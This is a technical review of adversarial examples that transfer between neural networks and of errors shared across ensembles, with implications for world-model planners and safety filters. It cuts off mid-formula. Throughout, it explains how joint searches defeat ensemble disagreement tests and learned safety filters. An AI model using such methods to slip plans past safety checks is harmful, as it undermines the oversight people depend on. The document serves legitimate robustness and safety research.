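# Adversarial inputs that transfer between models, and errors shared by every world model in an ensemble

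## Background: adversarial inputs, world models and ensembles

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that an optimization procedure has adjusted until a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images that a neural network classified correctly but misclassified after a change too small for people to see. They also found that an image built to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different images. Researchers now call this transfer.

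The transfer of adversarial inputs between learned models affects how well those models can check one another. A robot or other planning agent can choose its actions by searching through the predictions of a learned model of its surroundings. Its designers can train several such models and reject a plan when the models disagree. If the models share errors, the search may find a plan that fails even though every model predicts it will work. Most measurements of transfer come from image classifiers, and far fewer experiments have tested planners, so conclusions about planners rest partly on inference.

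### Adversarial inputs and transfer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the example that most introductions repeat. They moved each number in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but they reported that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

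The limit on how far an attacker may move the input is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. Here it applies to every number in the image separately. The recipe for spending it, the fast gradient sign method, takes one line:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each number in the image, and the entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that number increases the loss. The method changes every number by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

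Such small steps have a large effect because they add up. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ input numbers, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For an image of 150,000 numbers and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the change is roughly a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it raises the sum about as often as it lowers it, so the contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this gap on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. They described adversarial inputs as low-probability pockets that random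 sampling around an image would hardly ever hit.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label $t$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula for the targeted version, $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$, which lowers the loss for $t$, whereas the untargeted version raises the loss for $y$. A planner's search is closer to a targeted attack, because it pushes the model towards one specific output, the prediction that the plan reaches the goal.

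Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack the attacker has the target model's parameters, and in a black-box attack only its outputs or nothing at all. Transfer is what makes many black-box attacks possible. As Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, describe it, an attacker can train a local substitute, if necessary by sending queries to the target and learning from the answers, then build adversarial inputs against the substitute and use them on the target. (A planner has it easier than this attacker, since it runs the models it is searching against.)

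*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual measure of transfer, the fooling rate. If $P$ adversarial inputs fool the model they were built on, and $Q$ of those also fool the target model, the fooling rate is $Q/P$. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, it ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. For untargeted attacks, the rate counts any error on the target, so a picture that one network mislabels "gibbon" and another mislabels "teapot" counts as a transfer. Two models make the same mistake only when they give the same wrong output. For models that check each other, this stricter event is the one that matters, because a disagreement such as "gibbon" against "teapot" can raise an alarm.

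### World models and the planners that search them

A world model is a learned model, of any design, that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) counts a video generator as a candidate if its output represents how a robot's environment changes, but warns that a plausible-looking video does not prove that the model has captured the effects of the robot's actions.

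Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small and typical one. An encoder turns a camera image $o_t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$, called a latent state. A predictor takes the latent state and an action $a_t$ and outputs the next latent state, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$. To plan, the system encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, feeds a candidate action sequence through the predictor, and computes a cost,

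$$C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2,$$

the squared distance between the latent state predicted for the last step $H$ and the latent state $z_g$ of the goal. Only the two ends of this calculation come from real images. Everything in between is the predictor's own output, fed back in as its next input, so errors pile up as the plan gets longer. Maes and colleagues reduce the damage by carrying out only the first few actions and then planning again from a fresh image.

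The planner is separate from the world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive because it approximates what will happen, and the planner normative because it picks actions that score well on some objective. This distinction helps locate faults, since a bad outcome can come from wrong dynamics in the world model or from a wrong objective or search in the planner.

A common planner is the cross-entropy method. In each round, it samples many action sequences from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, ranks them by predicted cost, and refits the distribution to the best few so that the next samples land near them. In the pseudocode in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the new mean is the average of the $K$ best sequences, $\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum a$, the new covariance is the average of $(a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top$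 over the same sequences, and the mean after the last round becomes the plan. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that sample 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and refit to the best 30, so they evaluate 9,000 candidates for a single plan.

A candidate plan can rank high because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and the ranking step cannot distinguish the two cases. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial when it reaches the goal in the model's prediction but fails once the agent carries it out, and this report uses "adversarial plan" in the same sense. Such plans can arise without an attacker, because a planner searching for low predicted cost can find plans whose cost the model underestimates. The search also has no perturbation budget to keep it near familiar inputs unless the designers add one.

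### Safety checks made against a learned model

A separate safety check that uses the same world model inherits the model's errors, so it may miss such plans. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models* that an inaccurate predicted future can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that must stay out of two regions. A safety filter uses the world model to predict where each proposed action leads, and overrides the action if no safe continuation seems to remain. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of the regions. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe spot, so a filter that relies on such predictions would rate the drive as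 safe. The same weakness motivates *When World Models Lie* (2026), whose filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. This helps once the car is moving, but it can't help a planner compare plans that haven't been carried out, because there are no camera images to check the predictions against.

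Formal proofs of safety also depend on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems that come with a proof of safety relative to a world model, and they accept that people must then be able to trust the model. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step (a different $\epsilon$ from the perturbation budget), a plan with a proof of safety over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that is about 61%. The bound holds only if $\epsilon$ describes the steps the plan actually takes. An error rate measured on ordinary test data is weak evidence of the error rate on steps that a search picked because the model's predictions there were so favourable.

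### Why people use ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, whose outputs a system averages or compares. The hope is that members with different random starting parameters will agree where the data taught them the right answer and disagree where it did not. Seo and colleagues rely on this to repair their filter. They train several predictors of the next latent state, and the filter treats a transition as a failure if the spread of their predictions exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out data so that a chosen share of familiar transitions will pass. This controls false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee that any given share of bad predictions will exceed the threshold.

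Other systems use a disagreement penalty instead of a threshold, adding to a plan's cost an amount that grows with the spread. Both depend on the same quantity, and a little algebra shows what it leaves out. Write the prediction of member $k$ on an input $x$ as

$$f_k(x) = f^*(x) + s(x) + d_k(x),$$

where $f^*$ is the truth, $s$ is the error that all members have in common, and the individual deviations $d_k$ average to zero over the members. The spread depends only on the $d_k$. The shared error $s$ can be as large as it likes without changing the spread at all.

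The size of the shared error depends on what the members have in common, which is often a lot. The predictors of Seo and colleagues all learn from one dataset and read latent states from one encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that when an encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, a filter has to treat both alike. Any number of predictors behind that encoder must also treat them alike. For systems where one model both predicts and evaluates, Wang and colleagues list shared data and representations as causes of common-mode failure, the engineering term for redundant parts failing together.

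### What a plan must do to defeat an ensemble

A plan gets past an ensemble and does harm when three conditions hold together:

1. Every member predicts that the plan succeeds.
2. The members' predictions lie close enough together to pass the disagreement test.
3. The plan fails when the agent carries it out.

The second condition is stricter than the first, because members may all predict success and still predict quite different routes to it. Two classifiers make the same mistake if they give the same wrong label, but two world models output long lists of numbers that are never exactly equal, so the threshold determines what counts as the same mistake. With a penalty instead of a threshold, there is no fixed cutoff, and the adversarial plan only has to have a lower total of predicted cost and penalty than every plan that works.

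Whether this can happen in practice depends on three separate questions: whether such inputs exist, whether an error found on one model transfers to the others, and whether a joint search, which optimizes against all members at once, can find an input that defeats them all. Transfer matters most when a planner searches one model and the others check the finished plan. When the planner searches the whole ensemble, a low transfer rate gives little reassurance, because the search can directly target errors that the members share.

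*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) contains a small experiment on each of the last two questions. An evolutionary algorithm produced images that look like no object but that a classifier labels with confidence. Of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, 20.7% got the same top label from AlexNet, which has a different design. The algorithm then evolved images against three networks at once, scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, that average reached at least 90%, which means each network's confidence was at least 70%. One of the three, CaffeNet, is a close variant of AlexNet, so the ensemble was less varied than its size suggests. Still, the joint search succeeded on many classes even though only about a fifth of the images transferred from GoogLeNet to AlexNet.

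An ensemble protects much less against error when its models tend to err on the same inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant parts each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, independently, both fail at a rate of at most $1/n^2$, and they mention ensembles of models as a possible application. If five models each err on 1% of inputs, independently, all five err on $0.01^5$ of inputs, or 1 in 10 billion. If instead each of the other four errs on 60% of the inputs where the first errs, independently of one another, all five err on $0.01 \times 0.6^4$ of inputs, or about 0.13%. That is about 13 million times as many. The planner of Tian and colleagues tries 9,000 action sequences for one plan. Among that many sequences drawn at random, all five models would err on about 12. With independent errors, there would be about one such sequence in a million batches of that size.

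These numbers are for inputs that nobody searched for, and they count every joint error, including those that make a plan look worse than it is. A planner ranks candidates by predicted cost, so it searches for the joint errors that make a failing plan look good. The cross-entropy method is well suited to finding rare things. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) explains that the method grew out of an algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events. In the tutorial's first example, the shortest path through a small random network exceeds a given length about once in 75,000 random draws. The method drew 1,000 samples per round, and by the fifth round at least about a tenth of them exceeded that length.

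## ImageNet classifiers that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easy to count in image classifiers because each answer is a single label. The first tests used handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues found that errors transferred between networks with different numbers of layers and different activation functions. They were most surprised by transfer between networks trained on different images, because an error caused by chance in one training run should disappear in a second run on new data. They concluded that a network's blind spots depend on the data distribution in a non-obvious way.

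*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed an explanation a year later. If networks behave almost linearly, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, then a change to an image that aligns with one network's weights will also align with another's. This would also explain the paper's finding that different networks tend to give an adversarial image the same wrong label. But the evidence came from datasets with ten classes, where two networks picking wrong labels at random would agree one time in nine.

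### Transfer between five networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, repeated the test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They downloaded five trained networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and three versions of ResNet (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) that differ mainly in depth. They picked 100 photographs at random from those that all five networks classify correctly, so that no error could come from the original picture.

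Their attack takes 100 steps of gradient-based optimization to minimize $-\log(1 - p_y(x'))$, where $p_y(x')$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$ for the altered image $x'$. It has no explicit perturbation budget, and the step size settles how far the image moves. They measured that distance, the distortion, as the root mean square change over the $N$ numbers in the image,

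$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

With small steps, the distortion was between 1.2 and 1.6, slightly more than the change in the panda picture. Every image fooled its source network, the one the attack had optimized against, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. With larger steps, the distortion rose to about 23, a visible change, and the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. With random noise of about the same size, the five networks' accuracy was between 67% and 86%, so the size of the change explains only part of the drop.

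How closely the networks were related mattered less than one might expect. ResNet-50's accuracy was 17% on images built on VGG-16, and 18% and 21% on images built on two close relatives of ResNet-50. The larger distortion is probably the better comparison for a planner, because a planner's search normally has no limit on perturbation size.

### The same wrong label

These accuracies count any wrong label as a success for the attack. For the images built on VGG-16, Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' wrong labels. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label between 13% of the time (ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet) and 40% of the time (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). Two networks that picked uniformly at random among the 999 wrong labels would agree about 0.1% of the time.

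Real networks give some labels more often than others. "Jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of the answers from all five networks. Overlaps like this produce some agreement by chance, but not much. Three labels are among the five most common errors of both VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. If the two networks had drawn labels independently at those frequencies, they would have agreed on one of these three for about 2% of the images. The measured agreement between the two networks was 17%.

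The other four networks misclassified between 78 and 95 of the 100 images built on VGG-16, but each gave VGG-16's wrong label to only 15 to 19 of them. A system that compared VGG-16's label with a second network's would therefore have flagged more than 80 of the images, even though the second network was wrong about most of them.

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) centers on whether two networks that both misclassify an image give it the same wrong label. The paper calls this the same mistake if they do and a different mistake if they don't. A disagreement test misses only the same mistake, because the labels differ whenever the networks make different mistakes or only one of them is wrong.

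They tested networks on three datasets of small images with ten classes each. Most errors that transferred were same mistakes, where both networks gave the same wrong label. Across pairs of networks, the rate of same mistakes rose and fell with the overall rate of transfer (correlation above 0.99). So, at least with ten classes, a pair of models with a high fooling rate is likely to have many errors that comparing their labels can't catch. They attribute both same and different mistakes to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Different networks may use these patterns differently.

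However, the networks always made some different mistakes too. With one targeted attack, around 20% of the images that fooled the source network caused a different mistake in a second network with the same design, training data and starting weights. The two training runs differed only in random details such as the order of the images. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones. This is mildly encouraging for ensembles, because disagreement between even near-identical members can reveal some of their errors.

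Another test used photographs of 100 aircraft variants. When a targeted attack on one network also fooled another of a different design, the second network made the same mistake in 6% to 10% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 1% expected by chance. When one untargeted attack caused the two networks to make different mistakes, their wrong answers were often aircraft from the same manufacturer. A comparison of exact labels would flag such a pair, but a test with some tolerance, such as a threshold on the spread of world models' predictions, might not.

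### Different gradients, similar boundaries

If the near-linear explanation held on ImageNet, the networks' gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, which means that the directions are almost perpendicular. Moving an image a short distance $r$ along the first network's gradient changes the second network's loss by roughly

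$$\Delta J_2 \approx r\,\|\nabla_x J_2\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If both losses are equally steep, the second one grows at only 1% to 4% of the rate of the first. That fits the poor transfer at small distortions. The cosines are still larger than chance would produce, as two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative.

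The networks behave more alike on images farther from the original photograph. For a photograph of an anemone fish, Liu and colleagues mapped the label that each network gave to every point on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and one random direction. In all five maps, the correct label covered a patch around the original photograph, and the edges of the patch lay in nearly the same places, so an image that crosses the edge for one network has usually crossed it for the others. VGG-16's patch also had a small hole where only VGG-16 was wrong. An attack that stops in such a hole causes an error in only one network, which may partly explain why small changes transfer so badly.

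The maps also show networks making the same mistake. As the photograph was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first mislabeled it as "orange". Further out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets. The maps cover only one photograph, so they illustrate how transfer can happen but don't establish how often it happens this way.

### Searching against several networks at once

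Liu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which are closer to a planner's search. For each photograph, they chose a target label far in meaning from the correct one. When they optimized against a single network, that network gave the target label every time, but the other networks gave it to only 0% to 4% of the images. Raising the distortion to about 31 changed that range only to 0% to 5%. A second model might therefore catch nearly every targeted error when the attack is optimized against only one model.

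Then they optimized against four networks at once and kept the fifth for testing. The joint search minimizes

$$-\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{4} p^{(k)}_t(x')\Big),$$

where $p^{(k)}_t(x')$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the target label $t$. The distortion was again about 31, so the comparison with the single-network attack is fair. This table gives the results for each choice of the fifth network.

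| Network left out of the search | Target label from each of the four searched networks | Target label from the network left out | Images that fooled all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70–97% | 38% | at least 19 of 100 |
| ResNet-101 | 69–98% | 43% | at least 15 |
| ResNet-50 | 77–99% | 46% | at least 41 |
| VGG-16 | 63–78% | 24% | no minimum |
| GoogLeNet | 83–99% | 11% | at least 59 |

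The last column follows from the success rates of the individual networks. In the bottom row, the four networks did not assign the target label to 10, 13, 17 and 1 images, respectively. So at most 41 images failed on at least one network, and at least 59 received the target label from all four. A disagreement test on those four networks would have passed all 59. The search did not require the networks to agree, because its objective depends only on the average probability.

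The column for the left-out network shows how well a different safeguard would work, in which one model is kept out of the search and only checks the result. The left-out network gave the target label to 11% to 46% of the images, so it would have caught more than half of them in every case. The three ResNets did worst as checkers, probably because each had two relatives in the search, and GoogLeNet did best. In an untargeted joint search, a distortion of only 17 reduced the left-out network's accuracy to at most 6%. Its value in the targeted test therefore came from making different mistakes from the networks in the search, not from classifying the images correctly.

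The number of search steps also mattered. When they replaced the 100 steps with a single gradient step, the joint search reached the target label on about 1% of images, even for the networks it had optimized against. They suggest that a straight line through the space of images crosses few labels. In the plane around the anemone fish, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. Planners such as the cross-entropy method refine their candidates over many rounds, so they are more like the 100-step search than the single-step one.

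Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service whose models and training data they did not know. They judged that the service gave a label close to the target for 2% of the targeted images built on VGG-16 and for 18% of those built by a joint search. It gave labels such as "window" and "wall" to an image of a viaduct that had been altered towards the target "window screen".

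Waseda and colleagues ran a targeted attack with a perturbation budget on 5,000 images, first against a ResNet-18 alone and then against a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tested both sets of adversarial images on a VGG-16. Under the joint attack, the number of images on which ResNet-18 and VGG-16 made the same mistake rose from 426 to 842, while the number on which they made different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But the number of images that failed to fool ResNet-18 also rose, from 414 to 1,988. Within a small budget, errors shared by several networks are harder to find than errors in one network. A planner without a budget has more room to search for shared errors.

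In another experiment, they searched for images that would make two networks give two different wrong labels, both chosen in advance. On two of their datasets this worked more than 90% of the time, even for networks with the same design and starting weights. A search with access to both models can find inputs that make them agree or inputs that make them disagree. If a planner's objective penalizes disagreement, its search is rewarded for finding errors that the models share.

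### Images that also mislead people

Images optimized to fool several networks at once can also fool people who have little time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimized images against ten convolutional networks, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 or 40 out of 255, enough for people to notice but not enough to change what they see when they have time to look. The images had the intended effect 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that weren't used in the optimization.

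The experimenters then showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut off visual processing. The participants had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog", and made more errors on the adversarial images than on the originals. As a control, the experimenters turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its image, which keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its fit with the picture. Participants were more accurate with the flipped perturbations. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline statistically significant for spiders and snakes.

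In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane that the search had altered towards "dog" and have to press "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time, so the perturbations pushed them towards a particular error rather than only making the pictures harder to recognize. The effect was significant only among the faster responses. With unlimited time, people generally classified the images correctly, so a checker that processes its input differently, or for longer, may avoid errors shared by all the models used in the search.

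### Harder search on a single network

The joint searches above had access to several models. When a planner searches only one model and the others check its plan, it matters whether a harder search makes the plan's errors more or less likely to transfer to the others. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared attacks on four closely related networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights, a third with another activation function, and the larger Inception v4. Each attack could change every pixel value by up to 16.

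The attacks that fooled their source network more often were less likely to transfer to another network. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, gave its source network an error rate of 62% to 70%, and 47% to 59% of the images that fooled it also fooled another network. An iterated version raised the source's error rate to between 73% and 79%, but only 30% to 46% of its successes transferred. A third attack, which pushed the image step by step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, fooled its source at least 99% of the time and transferred in 9% to 15% of cases.

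Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, though they did not test this. The third attack also has a different goal from the other two, so the smaller gap between the one-step method and its iterated version is cleaner evidence. If the pattern held for planners, a long search on one world model would tend to produce errors specific to that model, which could be detected by comparing its predictions with those of the others.

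Later work shows that the pattern depends on the search method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred published attacks on 1,000 images, with the same limit of 16 on the change to each pixel value. Most of the attacks start from a single ResNet-50. The plain iterated method again fooled its source almost always (99.6%) but transferred poorly, succeeding on 8% to 37% of images across seven other networks. Adding momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier ones, raised those rates to between 15% and 58% and still fooled the source 99.9% of the time. OPS, the best single-source method, averages over randomly transformed versions of the image. It fooled the source on 99.8% of images and the other networks on 91% to 99%.

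Targeted transfer from one network has changed even more. Liu and colleagues saw a success rate of at most 5%. The L2T method, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, used a smaller perturbation and ResNet-50 alone to make the other seven networks give its chosen label to between 42% and 94% of the images. A second model that took no part in the search is therefore much weaker protection than the 2016 results implied, at least against a search designed to transfer.

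Ordinary planners are not designed this way, but they may share one of the ingredients. Wang and colleagues report that attacks transfer better when they end in flat regions, where small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. The cross-entropy method averages its best samples, which also favors broad regions of low predicted cost over isolated points. Its errors might therefore transfer better than those of a plain gradient search, but the benchmark can't test this because it includes no planners.

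### From convolutional networks to transformers

Four of the eight standard networks in the benchmark are vision transformers or hybrids of them. Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The other four networks are convolutional, like all those that Liu and colleagues used, and slide small filters across the image. If combining different designs protects an ensemble, attacks should transfer less well between the two groups than within them.

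Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 transfer less often to transformers than to other convolutional networks, but the size of the gap depends on the attack. One method that warps the image during the search succeeded on 94% to 99% of images against the convolutional networks and 60% to 83% against the transformers. The plain iterated attack succeeded on 18% to 37% and 8% to 16%, respectively. OPS nearly closed the gap, and its lowest success rate against a transformer was 91%.

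A joint attack on all four convolutional networks, using the averaging approach of Liu and colleagues, fooled those four at least 99% of the time and the transformers 32% to 68% of the time. The corresponding attack on ResNet-50 alone fooled the transformers less than half as often, at 15% to 28%. A newer method that samples many slightly different versions of a network raised the success rate against the transformers to between 54% and 87%.

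Results vary most for targeted errors. In the benchmark's targeted test of ensemble attacks, plain averaging produced the chosen label on fewer than 1% of images on any transformer, while two newer methods produced it on between 15% and 69%. A mixed ensemble would have caught almost everything from the first attack but missed a large part of what the other two produced. In all these tests, the attacks were optimized without the transformers, which were used only to check the results. A planner that optimizes against its whole ensemble would include them in the search, and the five-network experiment found much higher success rates on the networks included in the search than on the one left out.

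## Why transfer happens, and two settings built so that it fails

Whether the ImageNet results apply to world models depends on why adversarial inputs transfer. If models share errors because they learn the same patterns from the same data, an ensemble of world models probably shares errors too, but if the cause is specific to image classifiers, we can learn little about planners from these results.

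Researchers have proposed two explanations for transfer, a geometric one based on where the boundaries between classes lie in each model, and one based on patterns in the data. These explanations are fairly compatible. Two papers also describe settings in which transfer fails even though every model remains easy to fool, which helps show what transfer requires.

### Wide regions and nearby boundaries

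If adversarial inputs sat in tiny pockets, transfer would be surprising, because two networks would need pockets in the same place. Tramèr and colleagues found that the regions are wide. For a given image, the gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest, but many other directions also raise it. They looked for as many directions as possible that fool the network and lie at right angles to one another, so that each is a separate way of fooling it. If every direction must keep at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's effect on the loss, the largest possible number of them is

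$$k = \min\left(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. To have 44 such directions, a network must be so sensitive that a step with only about 15% of the gradient's effect still changes its answer.

They ran the search on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with perturbations of length up to 5, where length is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Each digit has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so changing every pixel by about 0.18 gives a length of 5. On average, 44.28 directions fooled the source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Both networks were fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. Random mixtures of the directions worked nearly as well as the originals, fooling the source network 99% of the time and the second network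 89% of the time.

Two convolutional networks shared much less. The search found an average of 15.18 directions on the source network, and only 2.24 transferred. Random mixtures of directions still fooled the source 80% of the time and the other network 63% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap. But the number of dimensions alone can't explain the overlap they measured, so the networks must have learned something in common. In a space of 784 dimensions, two unrelated flat regions of 44 dimensions each, both passing through the original image, would almost certainly meet nowhere else.

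Their measurements of decision boundaries point the same way. Suppose that, along some direction, the first network changes its label at distance $m_1$ from the original image and the second at distance $m_2$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in that direction passes both boundaries if

$$\epsilon > m_1 + |m_1 - m_2|,$$

because the right-hand side is never smaller than $m_2$. For a pair of neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary was 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.63. The sum is 2.27, less than half the budget of 5. An attack that spends its whole budget therefore overshoots the first boundary by much more than it needs to cross the second. The 0.63 is for a target hardened by training on adversarial inputs. For an ordinary target, the gap was only 0.32.

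These are averages, so some images have larger gaps. The gaps were also much larger when the source was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. For most pairs of models, though, the boundaries were close together in every kind of direction tested, including towards a real digit of another class and towards a random image. The similarity therefore extends beyond the directions that attacks use.

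Overshooting would explain why Liu and colleagues' ImageNet attacks transferred much better at larger distortions. But even when an input crosses both models' decision boundaries, the models may give different wrong answers.

### A perturbation made from the data alone

With only two classes, two models that are both wrong about the same input must agree. Tramèr and colleagues tested this case with images of 3s and 7s. They computed the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted each test digit by a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. They didn't use a model to build this perturbation. People could still read the digits, although some contained a faint trace of the other digit.

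The shift reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%, a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. The linear model was wrong on 61% of the shifted digits and the fully connected network on 57%, so they must have made the same error on at least 18%.

To tell 3s from 7s accurately, the linear model's weights must partly align with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, so shifting a digit along that difference pushes its score towards the other class. Tramèr and colleagues proved a similar result for models that first compute richer features, if those features roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network did not meet this condition, and it lost the least accuracy.

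The same kind of shift also worked on a task without images, detecting malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing fewer than 10 features per app on average reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. This is evidence that transfer isn't specific to vision, and it suggests looking for the cause in the training data.

### Training on deliberately mislabeled images

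Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial inputs exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows,

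$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. An example is a faint texture that helps to separate cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for using such features.

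To test whether non-robust features carry real information, they built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store the perturbed image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on a full set of such images, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

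The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The new network therefore learned something useful from the perturbations, which it could not have done if they were meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network.

That version chose the false label at random. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same false label, so all dogs, for example, might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong label for each class and get almost every test image wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned much of the link between the perturbations and the labels, a link that also holds in ordinary images.

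Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the perturbations in the random version also carry faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The harder version matters because its robust features as a whole still favor the original class, so relying on them would lower the score.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features misleads every network that learned it. They tested this by training five network designs on the mislabeled images from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs more often fooled the designs that learned more from those images, as the explanation predicts, though five designs are a small sample.

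### Errors that belong to one network

In a reply, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial inputs don't depend on shared features. His attack on a network $f$ also used ten other networks $f_i$ of the same design, each trained from its own random starting weights. It minimized

$$L(f, x', t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_i L(f_i, x', y),$$

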